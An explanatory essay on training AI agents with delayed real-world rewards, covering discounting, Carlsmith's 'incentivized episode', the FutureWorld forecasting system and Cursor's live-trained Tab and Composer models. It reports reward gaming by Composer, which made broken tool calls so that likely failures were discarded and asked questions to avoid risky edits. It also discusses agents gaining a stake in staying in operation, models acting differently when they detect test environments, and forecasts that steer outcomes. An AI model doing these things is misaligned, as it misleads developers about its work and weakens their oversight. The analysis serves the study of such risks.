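# Learning from delayed real-world outcomes: does it give AI agents longer-term motivations?

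## How training sets the span of time an agent is rewarded for

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. For language models, the reward has mostly come from quick checks, such as a unit test or a rater's preference between two replies. Some developers now also base it on later events, such as whether a programmer keeps a suggested edit, a forecast comes true, or a customer returns. This may affect the motivations agents develop, because an agent working towards a result weeks away has some reason to stay in operation and keep its access until then, while an agent whose concerns end with a five-minute task has much less.

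Suppose a coding agent writes a patch, a small change to an existing program. The patch passes review but fails in production three weeks later, and the developer updates the model on that failure. Whether this update trains the model to choose future actions because of their effects three weeks on depends partly on how the update is calculated.

### The update rule

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. A policy π is the rule that turns what the agent observes, its state *s*, into an action *a*, usually by way of probabilities; here the policy is the trained model. A reward *r* is the number attached to an action in a state. An episode is a stretch of interaction that runs until some terminal state, after which everything resets and a new one begins. Its length can vary, as a conversation with a chatbot does. The return from step *t* is the sum of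 the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step it lies ahead:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{N} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

where *N* is the last step of the episode.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve the credit or blame for a reward. Using the return is a crude solution because it gives every action in the episode a share of every later reward, whether or not the action contributed to it. Actions get no share of earlier rewards. Murphy justifies this by causality: a reward cannot depend on later actions, so the terms that pair an action with an earlier reward drop out of the sum.

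The oldest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, uses the return directly. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the update in its simplest form:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{N} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and α for the size of the adjustment. In words: for each action in the episode, find the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that this action becomes more probable in this state, multiply the nudge by the return that followed the action, and add up the results. A negative return reverses the nudge, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, and the action becomes less probable. That is what happens to the failed patch. (Many systems subtract an expected score from the return, or replace part of it with a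 learned estimate called a value function. Both changes alter the number that multiplies the nudge and leave the rest of the rule alone.)

The subscripts in the formula count steps, not hours. Suppose the coding agent made forty tool calls, the last of which submitted the patch, and the developer enters the failure as a reward of −1 at the fortieth step. With γ at 0.99, the submission gets a return of −1 and the first call gets −0.99³⁹, or about −0.68. The returns would be the same if a test suite had rejected the patch after ten seconds.

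Elapsed time affects training if the developer builds it in, for example by recording the three weeks as 504 hourly steps of waiting. Discounted back to the submission, the failure would then have a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁴, about 0.006, and almost no effect on the update. A reward formula that uses dates would also make elapsed time matter. Both are choices about how to write the log, and the learning rule itself stays the same.

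### What a late reward changes

The doctoral thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "delayed reward". In chess, single moves are hard to score, so designers often give one reward for the result of the game, which the thesis also calls sparse reward. A reward can also belong to one identifiable action but arrive late. The thesis concludes that late arrival usually makes little difference to the trained agent's final performance and mainly slows learning, as long as somebody can match the reward to the action that earned it. For the patch, this means tracing the production failure to a particular change by a particular agent. Without that trace, the delay becomes a credit assignment problem. In the thesis's traffic light example, the effect of one light on congestion is hard to score, while the average journey time is easy to measure but available only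 at the end.

Delayed feedback can slow learning considerably. In *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020) study a learner that finds out how each episode went only some number of episodes later. They measure its regret, the gap between its total cost and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. When the delayed feedback covers the costs of all the options, their bound on regret grows as √(K + D), where K is the number of episodes and D is the sum of all the delays. Ignoring the other factors in the bound, 10,000 episodes without delay give a bound of 100, or 0.01 per episode. If each result comes 100 episodes late, D is a million and the bound rises to about 1,005, or 0.10 per episode. Both averages still shrink towards zero as the number of episodes grows, and regret is measured against the same policy in both cases,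 so this kind of delay slows learning without changing its target.

*Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP* (2023) names two practical difficulties, late updates and the need to explore without feedback. If a coding agent writes a thousand patches a day and each is judged after three weeks, it will have written 21,000 patches before the first result arrives, too late to improve any of them.

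There is a further complication: over those three weeks the developer has probably changed the model. The update rule assumes that the current policy chose the actions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an account of a code-completion model that learns from its users, make the point in practical terms: after an update, the samples in hand come from the previous policy, and the gradient estimate no longer holds for the new one. The standard repair is the importance ratio,

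$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where π_b is the version of the model that acted. If the old version gave an edit a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.05, the ratio is 0.25 and the edit counts for a quarter as much in the update. The logic is that of reweighting a survey. The current model would seldom make this edit, so the edit's fate says less about how the current model performs on average. To compute the ratio later, the developer has to store each action's probability along with the action.

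For a whole episode, the correction is the product of the ratios at every step, which can become very large or very small. Over forty tool calls, the product is about 45 if each call is 10% more probable under the new model, and about 0.015 if each is 10% less probable. Murphy notes that the full product gives a correct estimate on average, provided the old policy had some chance of doing everything the new one might do, but its variance grows as the two policies drift apart. Practical systems therefore cap the ratios. In IMPALA, a game-playing system that Murphy describes, a cap of 1 worked best. Capping introduces some bias, because the system then evaluates a policy somewhere between the old one and the new one.

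This correction does not include elapsed time. If the developer had frozen the model for the three weeks, every ratio would be 1 and the late update would equal the prompt one. The ratio also doesn't correct for changes in the environment. In Murphy's derivation, the terms for the environment's behaviour cancel because the same environment appears in the numerator and the denominator. If other people have rewritten a codebase in the meantime, the environment is different, and the ratio does not account for this because it compares only the two policies.

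### Discounting counts steps

The discount factor, γ, is the only part of the rule that deals with how far in the future a reward comes. It gives successive rewards weights of 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ), a figure often called the effective horizon. In Murphy's interpretation, discounting treats the interaction as if it had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, so an agent with a factor of 0.99 should expect about a hundred more steps. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is called myopic. If episodes have a known length, a designer can set γ to 1, and then only the end of the episode limits how far ahead rewards count.

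Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ at 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealized agents, uses a stricter definition that lets the user choose how much weight to leave out. The third column below applies this definition with 5% left out. The last two columns convert the effective horizon to clock time for two agents.

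| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Steps that hold 95% of the weight | With steps of 0.1 seconds | With steps of one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 29 | 1 second | 10 days |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 299 | 10 seconds | 100 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 2,995 | 100 seconds | 2.7 years |

A robot controller and a purchasing agent can therefore have the same discount factor even though their effective horizons in real time differ by a factor of nearly a million. Readers can work out the time span that γ = 0.99 implies only if they also know how long each step lasts.

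Within an episode, discounting favors reaching a reward in fewer steps, however long those steps take. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Other things equal, an agent would therefore do better under this rule by taking one action with a slow result than five actions with a quick one.

### Delay, influence and credited span

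People often conflate three things when they discuss "long-horizon" training. The wall-clock delay is the real time between an action and its reward. Influence over the outcome is whether the agent's action can change the event that the reward measures. The credited span is the sequence of the agent's own decisions that share one reward. The table starts with a simple case and then varies one of the three at a time.

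| Case | Wall-clock delay | Influence over the outcome | Credited span |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent writes a patch in a single step and a test suite scores it | One minute | Yes | One decision |
| Same patch and same test, but the result waits in a queue before the update | Three weeks | Yes | One decision |
| The agent predicts whether somebody else's patch will pass the test | One minute | No | One decision |
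| The agent reaches its patch through forty quick commands, and one test result scores them all | One minute | Yes | Forty decisions |

The queue is the case people most often misjudge. The model learns nothing for three weeks, but the reward depends on what the code did in its first minute, so a policy that considered only that minute would lose no reward. In the prediction case, the agent cannot affect the outcome, so it can raise its score only by predicting better, however long the wait. Of these cases, only the forty commands let an early action earn reward by putting the agent in a better position to act later. Staying in operation can help in this way. An agent that has already made its only decision gains nothing from staying on, unless that decision started something that needs the agent to keep running.

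### The incentivized episode

The philosopher Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the span of time that training gives an agent reason to attend to, which is not quite the same as any of the three quantities. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of a longer report on AI systems that feign good behaviour during training, he defines it for a model that acts at a time t1 as "the temporal unit after t1 that training actively punishes the model for not optimizing". Only consequences inside that span can directly affect the updates, so a model could ignore consequences outside it without any gradient pushing it to stop.

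The length of the training run limits the span of time an agent can be rewarded for. If training lasts from 1 January to 1 July, no update can respond to anything that happens more than six months after an action. The span may be much shorter than that. In Carlsmith's example, a model acts at t1, the action brings in some gold coins at t5, and a gradient applied at t6 depends on how many. On his account, the span ends at t5, when the coins arrive.

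Carlsmith does not discuss such a case, but it follows that a reward measured on day 30 extends the incentivized episode to 30 days, even for an agent that acted only once, on day 0. The episode lasts until the last event that can still change the reward. Here, anything the agent's action causes before day 30 can change the reward and, through it, the update. Discounting cannot shorten the episode, because all 30 days fall inside one step. The patch in the queue, by contrast, has an incentivized episode of about a minute, because its test result was settled within a minute. If the agent's action could alter the stored result, however, the episode would last until the developer read the record.

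Engineers use the word "episode" more loosely, for any natural unit that ends in a reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode and warns against assuming that the two coincide. They can differ in language-model pretraining, where the intuitive episode might be the prediction of a single next word-piece. As Carlsmith understands the transformer architecture, training also favours computation at one position that helps with predictions at later ones, so it can favour looking beyond the next word-piece.

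A reader's comment under Carlsmith's text proposes defining the episode as everything on a causal path from action to reward. This definition usefully covers places as well as times. For the patch, the path runs through the reviewer, the deployment system, the users and the tool that records failures. A policy could in principle improve its score by acting on any of these, and measuring the outcome later usually makes the list longer.

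Carlsmith restricts the definition of the incentivized episode to consequences that have occurred by the time of the update. An expert could instead predict at t2 how many coins an action will bring at t5, and the developer could apply the gradient at t3. If the prediction is good, the update will be much like one made after t5. Carlsmith doesn't count the predicted coins as part of the incentivized episode, but notes that this method offers a way to train agents with long horizons on short episodes. In the essay *Non-myopia stories*, a code reviewer scores each new feature by guessing how many users it will bring to the company. A model that learns to make the same guess and pick features accordingly is working for growth over months, even though each of its episodes ended the same day.

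### Ability, behaviour and goals

How far ahead an agent can plan is separate from how far ahead its goals lie. A model may be able to predict that a library will drop a function next month and still use that function in a patch, because only passing today's review ever affected its reward. Training on failures that appear three weeks later could change this behavior without improving the model's forecasting. An agent can also aim for a distant result and plan for it badly.

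A second gap lies between the behaviour that training rewards and the goal, if any, that a model acquires. The update makes certain actions more or less probable in certain states, but it doesn't specify why the model should take them. After many three-week failures, a model might have picked up only habits, such as writing more tests and touching fewer shared files, without representing the third week at all. Or it might aim for patches that survive three weeks, sound code with no date attached, or a good entry in the failure log. Carlsmith illustrates the general point with a model trained to collect as many coins as it can in ten minutes. It could learn the goal of collecting coins over all time, because that goal may score just as well.

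Commenters on *Non-myopia stories* disagree about which of these is likely. *Non-myopia stories* imagines an AI that earns reward for the stamps it collects each day. One commenter doubts that such training would produce a stamp maximizer, and expects it to produce behaviours similar to those that led to stamps in the past. This commenter thinks planning would win out only if the agent's model of the world were very accurate, nothing in the environment exploited its errors, and no rule that needed less computation did as well. Another replies that training should favour planners, because they adapt to new circumstances before suffering the losses that would teach an agent that acts from habit.

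For patches, the first view seems the better guide to early training, since a single number that arrives three weeks later carries little information and a few careful habits would prevent many failures. The first view is weaker for models that can already reason about deployment before the first training update. These models can already plan, so training only has to make them do it more often.

The update on the failed patch puts pressure on the model that review alone would not, because a policy that writes code to please reviewers now scores worse than one whose code lasts. The reward record cannot show whether the model has come to care about the third week, since the habits and the various goals all earn the same score on the recorded cases. Telling them apart would require a case where they lead to different patches, such as one where an available change is sure to hold for three weeks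 but break in the fourth month.

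## Forecasting agents rewarded when events resolve: FutureWorld

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains language-model agents on forecasting questions every day, using real outcomes as the reward. An agent that gives a probability for tomorrow's temperature in Dallas has to wait for its score, but it can't affect the weather. Forecasting therefore differs from the case of a patch that fails after three weeks, where the reward is also late but the agent helped to cause the outcome.

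### The daily cycle

FutureWorld collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on 18 April. A language model removes questions that are unsafe, trivial or impossible to settle from public evidence. About 2,000 questions a day remain, and the system picks 500 of them, balancing subject areas and reducing near-duplicates.

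At 20:00 the agent receives the day's questions, which should all resolve the next day. It must search the web at least once for each question before giving a probability. The system stores the whole run, including the queries, search results and forecast. At 20:30 the next day, the system tries to fetch the outcomes, fills in the missing rewards, and replays the completed runs to update the model by policy gradient. The update skips the text of the search results, since the agent did not write it.

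The reward is minus the squared error of the forecast, a measure known as the Brier score:

$$r = -(p - z)^2$$

Here *p* is the announced probability, and *z* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is 0.7, this forecast averages −0.21, while a forecast of 0.5 or 0.9 averages −0.25. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if forecasting the true probability always gives the best expected score. An answer without a valid probability earns −1.

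Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and had each make four attempts at every question. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes attempts that score above the average of the four more probable and those that score below it less probable.

If the system keeps to its timetable, each update trains the model on forecasts made by the previous version. The agent answers Tuesday's questions at 20:00, and at 20:30 the system updates the model using Monday's questions, so the model has already changed once when Tuesday's outcomes arrive on Wednesday. An importance ratio can correct for a gap of one version. If outcomes took ninety days to arrive and updates stayed daily, the gap would be about ninety versions.

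The actions that receive credit for the outcome, by contrast, are only a few searches and a forecast, so the agent would gain nothing by continuing to run until the outcome arrives.

A different design could change this without giving the agent any power over events. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable forecasting environments, an agent forecasts the same event on several dates and can pass a notebook from one date to the next. If a developer gave the whole series a single reward, the agent could be rewarded for writing a note on Monday that improved its forecast on Friday. It would then have a reason to prepare for its own later work.

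### Results after eight days

After eight days of training, Han and colleagues tested the original models and all the daily versions on the same 500 questions, on the same day, so that differences in question difficulty would not be mistaken for progress. Accuracy generally rose with training, while squared error and calibration error fell. Calibration error is the gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events happen. Forecasts improved in most subject areas. Han and colleagues plot these gains but do not report the exact values.

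FutureWorld also reports results on a smaller daily benchmark of at most 50 questions, including multiple-choice and numerical ones. Over five days of this benchmark, all three models did better after training, and on some days a trained model beat GPT-5.4 with web search. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is fairly noisy. On four days for which the paper prints GPT-5.4's results, its overall score ranged from 21.72 to 47.43 out of 100.

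The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn from rewards that arrive a day late. It cannot show what effect the delay had, because no comparison model received the same rewards immediately.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

Over five days, the system found no answer for an average of 35.65% of the questions at the scheduled time. Some websites had not yet published the result, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. FutureWorld discards these questions after a single attempt. At that rate, about 322 out of 500 questions would reach the update, and the agent's work on the other 178 would be wasted.

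The discarded questions are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose a football team wins 60% of the matches it plays, and one match in ten is postponed. The probability that it wins a match scheduled for tomorrow is 0.54. But if the system drops postponed matches, a forecast of 0.60 earns the highest average reward, because the model gets feedback only on matches that took place. The same bias would arise wherever the chance of finding an answer depends on the answer.

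Discarding unresolved questions also limits training to short delays. FutureWorld chooses questions that should resolve within a day and drops those that don't, so outcomes that become known more than about 24 hours after the forecast can't affect an update. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes useful feedback and leave longer delays to future work. Their benchmark waits two days before it collects answers, which raises the share it can score. The training loop could also retry later, though it would then update on somewhat older runs.

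### The same reward without the wait

Most developers of forecasting models avoid the delay by asking about events that are already over but happened after the model's latest training data. The model still has to predict the outcome, and the developer can score its answer at once. *OpenForecaster*, which describes one such project, explains that with events still in the future, the developers would wait at least weeks for a useful signal.

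In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the same reward as FutureWorld on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. They later added 100,000 generated questions. The model saw each question once, in chronological order, along with news headlines from before the forecast date. On 1,265 later questions, the average squared error fell from 0.215 for the original model to 0.190 for the best trained version, which combined seven forecasts. The error was 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices.

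Jeen and Aitchison, working with the forecasting company Mantic, report a similar experiment in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 10,000 resolved questions, again with the Brier score as reward. Its score on a forecasting tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 0 means answering 50% every time and 100 means perfect foresight. In both projects the developers collected the evidence before training, so the models learned to interpret evidence but not to look for it.

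*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) puts the search back into training. The agent searches the web while it works on an old question, and filters remove anything published after the forecast date. Training cut its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 test questions its average squared error was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest commercial model in the comparison. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts were still not informative on average, despite their improved calibration.

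| Project | Training questions | Wait for the outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 500 a day for eight days, before discards | About a day | Agent searches the live web |
| Turtel and colleagues | 10,000 resolved, then 100,000 generated | None | Headlines collected beforehand |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000 resolved | None | Research prepared beforehand |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 resolved | None | Agent searches, with later material filtered out |

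The projects used different models and test questions, so their scores cannot be ranked against one another. But they show that how long a model waits for its reward is separate from how far ahead it forecasts. Afifi and colleagues trained models on events 7 to 90 days after the forecast date and scored each answer immediately. FutureWorld asked only about the next day and made its models wait a day for their rewards.

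The delay does protect against leaks, because the result isn't online when the agent makes its forecast. A search about an old event can easily turn up the answer. To prevent this, Afifi and colleagues needed a list of blocked websites, a date filter and a second language model. In one run they publish, the filter also rejected a Wikipedia article on the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal, which happened years before the event in question. Old questions also bring selection problems. If a question about whether something will happen by a deadline is settled well before that deadline, the answer is probably yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore restricted their test to questions scheduled to close before they built the dataset.

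These problems may partly explain why good results on old questions are hard to repeat. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, most claims that AI systems match the best human forecasters are based on resolved questions, and as of May 2026 nobody had reliably reproduced those results in large live tests.

Even with live questions, some of the improvement could come from learning to look up the odds, because FutureWorld lets its agents read prediction markets. Afifi and colleagues found that every model they tested moved its forecast close to the market's once it could see the price, so they hid the price during training. Han and colleagues list the price's effect as an open problem.

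Standard GRPO can undo the honesty that the Brier score rewards, regardless of how long outcomes take to arrive, because it divides each attempt's advantage over its group by the spread of scores in the group. If an event has a probability of 0.7 and two attempts forecast 0.7 and 0.9, the attempt that scores better always gets +1 and the other −1, however large the difference between their scores. The 0.9 forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so on balance training moves the model towards 0.9 even though that forecast has the worse average score. When Turtel and colleagues used the standard method without safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. The Thinking Machines experiment also left the division out. Han and colleagues mention no such change, though their models' calibration improved.

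### When a forecast changes the event

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if announcing the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research on scoring rules assumes this and that McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956. Forecasts that can change what they predict are called performative. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely.

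Suppose that after the newspaper announces *p*, the probability of a run is

$$q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

Only one forecast agrees with its own consequences. If the newspaper announces 0.5, the probability becomes 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty. The expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = 0.2 + 0.2p - 0.2p^2$$

This equals *q*(1 − *q*), which measures how unpredictable the event is, plus (*p* − *q*)², which measures how far the announced probability is from the true one.

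| Announcement | Probability that results | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the highest expected error. Announcing 0 or 1 is wrong by 0.2, but it makes the event easier to predict, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds. The score also rewards a probable bank run as much as an improbable one.

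A weaker influence can also distort the forecast. If the probability is 0.56 + 0.2*p*, the honest forecast is 0.70, but the best-scoring one is about 0.77, which produces a true probability of about 0.71. This lowers the expected error only slightly, from 0.210 to 0.207. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is at an extreme. For yes-or-no questions, they show that a scoring rule can make the distortion as small as desired if the forecast's influence has a known limit. Such a rule has to make accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, and no rule can do this with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs an alternative for a model in which the user can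 audit forecasts.

FutureWorld, as described, gives its agents almost no way to exploit this. They can send search queries and submit a probability, which the system stores until the outcome is known. They cannot post online, make trades or edit the websites that supply the answers. Their forecasts also don't affect which questions they get later, so an agent cannot earn reward by changing its own future data.

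Publishing the forecasts before the events resolved would let them influence the outcomes, at least for questions about markets or politics. Whether training would then teach the model to use that influence depends on how the update compares attempts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a learner which adjusts its forecast while treating the outcome probabilities as fixed can settle on honest fixed points, where the forecast matches the probability it produces. GRPO does something close to this, because it scores all four attempts at a question against the same outcome. Suppose the bank-run model announces 0.6, which makes the probability 0.56. An unpublished attempt at 0.56 would score better on average against the same outcomes, so training moves the model's forecast down towards 0.5. Any benefit from making the event more predictable raises the scores of all four attempts, so it mostly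 cancels out when they are compared.

If the model made only one attempt per question and that attempt was compared with the model's usual score, that benefit would no longer cancel out. Announcing 0.7 has a lower expected error than announcing 0.6, so training would move the model's forecasts up towards 1. A developer who published forecasts and made this seemingly minor change to save computation would therefore be rewarding the model for influencing events.

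## Coding agents updated from users within hours: Cursor's Tab and Composer

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains two of its models on what programmers do with their output. Tab suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code on request. Unlike FutureWorld's forecasters, Tab and Composer can affect the events that set their reward, because what they write influences whether the user keeps it. Nearly everything public about this training, including the results, comes from Cursor.

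### Tab: accepted, rejected or silent

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which amounts to over 400 million requests a day. Often the programmer's next action is impossible to guess, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model in 2022 to score each suggestion and hid those that scored below 15%, according to Jackson and colleagues. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to decide when not to show a suggestion.

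In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The average reward is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. It is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted, and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. The same method works for any threshold *c*, because a reward of 1 − *c* for an acceptance and −*c* for a rejection averages *p* − *c*. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there.

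Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement would then come from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

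The incentivized episode is much shorter than the two-hour update cycle. Under the simplified reward, it ends when the user accepts or rejects the suggestion, usually within seconds. Code that the user deletes a minute later still receives a reward of 0.75. An outside reproduction, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), counts a suggestion as rejected after ten seconds without a keypress. Its small model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but a language model, not programmers, graded the completions, so the result provides little evidence about learning from users.

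### Composer's five-hour cycle

By March 2026 Cursor was training Composer in a similar way, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals. It then updates the model's weights and runs the new version through tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version to users. The process takes about five hours.

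Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated coding environments. Cursor added real users because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, adds that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and then behaves differently from how it behaves in production. But live training cannot replace the simulations. Programmers will not use a bad model, so Composer has to be good before it can get feedback from them.

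Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and can also serve to select between versions. It reports three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and doesn't specify how long an edit had to survive to count as persisting. The first two changes are modest, though with Cursor's traffic even small differences should be measurable. They are evidence that users reacted somewhat better to the trained model, but they don't establish that its code was better in ways users had not yet noticed.

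### Two exploits

Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read files or use the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward for them.

A simple calculation shows how an update rule can produce this. Suppose a valid attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns −1, for an average of −0.8. A discarded attempt adds nothing to the update, so it has the same effect as a reward of 0. Training therefore makes valid attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. On an easy task, where valid attempts average +0.8, training has the opposite effect. The model ends up breaking its calls mainly on tasks it would have failed. Jackson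 and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but this process doesn't require the model to understand Cursor's filter.

FutureWorld also discards examples when an event's outcome can't be determined, but its agents can't influence which examples are discarded. Composer could get its own failures removed from the training data by making broken tool calls, until Cursor began counting those calls as negative examples.

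The second exploit was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose reward for bad code it hadn't written. Tab can also avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which always earns 0, but showing a suggestion earns more on average once its chance of acceptance passes 25%. Composer's incentive to put off edits never reversed in this way because of a quirk in the reward function, which Cursor doesn't explain. A reward that only deducted points for bad edits would have this effect, because even an edit with a 95% chance of success would score worse on average than a question.

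Left alone, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both exploits relied on gaps in the reward. When the agent made a broken call, the whole failed task dropped out of the calculation. The reward also covered the quality of edits but apparently not the inconvenience to a programmer who wanted the work done and got a question instead. It seems to have ignored what happened after the question, too. If the question had shared in the reward for the edit that eventually followed, asking would often have only delayed the penalty for a bad edit. Neither exploit required long-range planning, because each worked within a single response.

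Cursor argues that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, where it just earns the model a higher score. Users who want their work finished will complain, so each exploit becomes a bug report. This is plausible for missing edits, which users notice straight away, but much less so for hidden security flaws.

### What the first hour leaves out

When Cursor described the system, Composer was getting feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time a user might undo the change, run the program, or paste in an error message. Composer could therefore earn reward for code that works when the user first tries it, and possibly for a summary that makes the user feel the job is done.

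Many consequences of a code change come later:

- a colleague rejects it in review the next morning
- an overnight test run fails
- the program breaks in production three weeks later, as in the earlier example of the patch
- an attacker finds a security hole
- a library update breaks a shortcut the agent took
- the next programmer needs an extra day to understand the code

A reward based on the first hour doesn't change if any of these problems happens later. Composer may still avoid some of them, because it learned good habits elsewhere or because careful code also tends to work in the first hour, but this reward gives it no further reason to.

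Code can change a lot within days. *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes a study of 110,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. About half of the additions written by humans were still unchanged after three days, compared with well under half of those written by agents. Part of this gap may reflect the kinds of projects involved. About 75% of the pull requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, went to projects that no other user had starred, compared with about 40% of those from humans, and code in personal projects may change quickly whoever writes it. Quality could also decline over months as AI-assisted changes accumulate, even if reviewers approved each one. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) raises this possibility and cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code.

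The early feedback may also be getting less informed. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of Cursor's users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. If a programmer hasn't read the code, a lack of complaints in the first hour is weak evidence that it is good.

Cursor also collects measures that take longer to observe. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. They use it to compare versions of the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools and instructions, and don't describe it as a training reward. ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation and Agent-Based Development Tools* (2025) summarizes a discussion from that year in which Cursor's team also considered whether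 users switch to another model or leave the product.

Rewarding a 30-day Keep Rate would extend Composer's incentivized episode to 30 days. It would favour durable code, but code can also last because it is so entangled with other code that people avoid removing it. Writing entangled code could increase reward over 30 days, though an hour is too short for this to matter much.

### Why Cursor wants fast feedback

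If Composer changes every five hours, feedback that arrives three days later applies to a model about fourteen versions old. Importance ratios can partly correct for this. But Jackson and colleagues report that the live reward is noisy even when all the data come from the current model, so each update needs a large batch. Older data would make training even harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

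For example, suppose users are happiest when Composer asks a clarifying question on 10% of requests, and the current version asks on 2%. Feedback on this version would train the model to ask more often. If the next fourteen updates all rely on feedback about versions that asked too rarely, the model could reach 20% before the first complaints about too many questions come in.

Cursor could avoid this by waiting for all the feedback before each update, but that would limit how often the model can improve. A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year, a three-day cycle about 120, and a three-week cycle 17. Waiting would also leave processors idle for longer. Cassano says they already sit idle for long periods because Cursor's live training uses only data from the current model.

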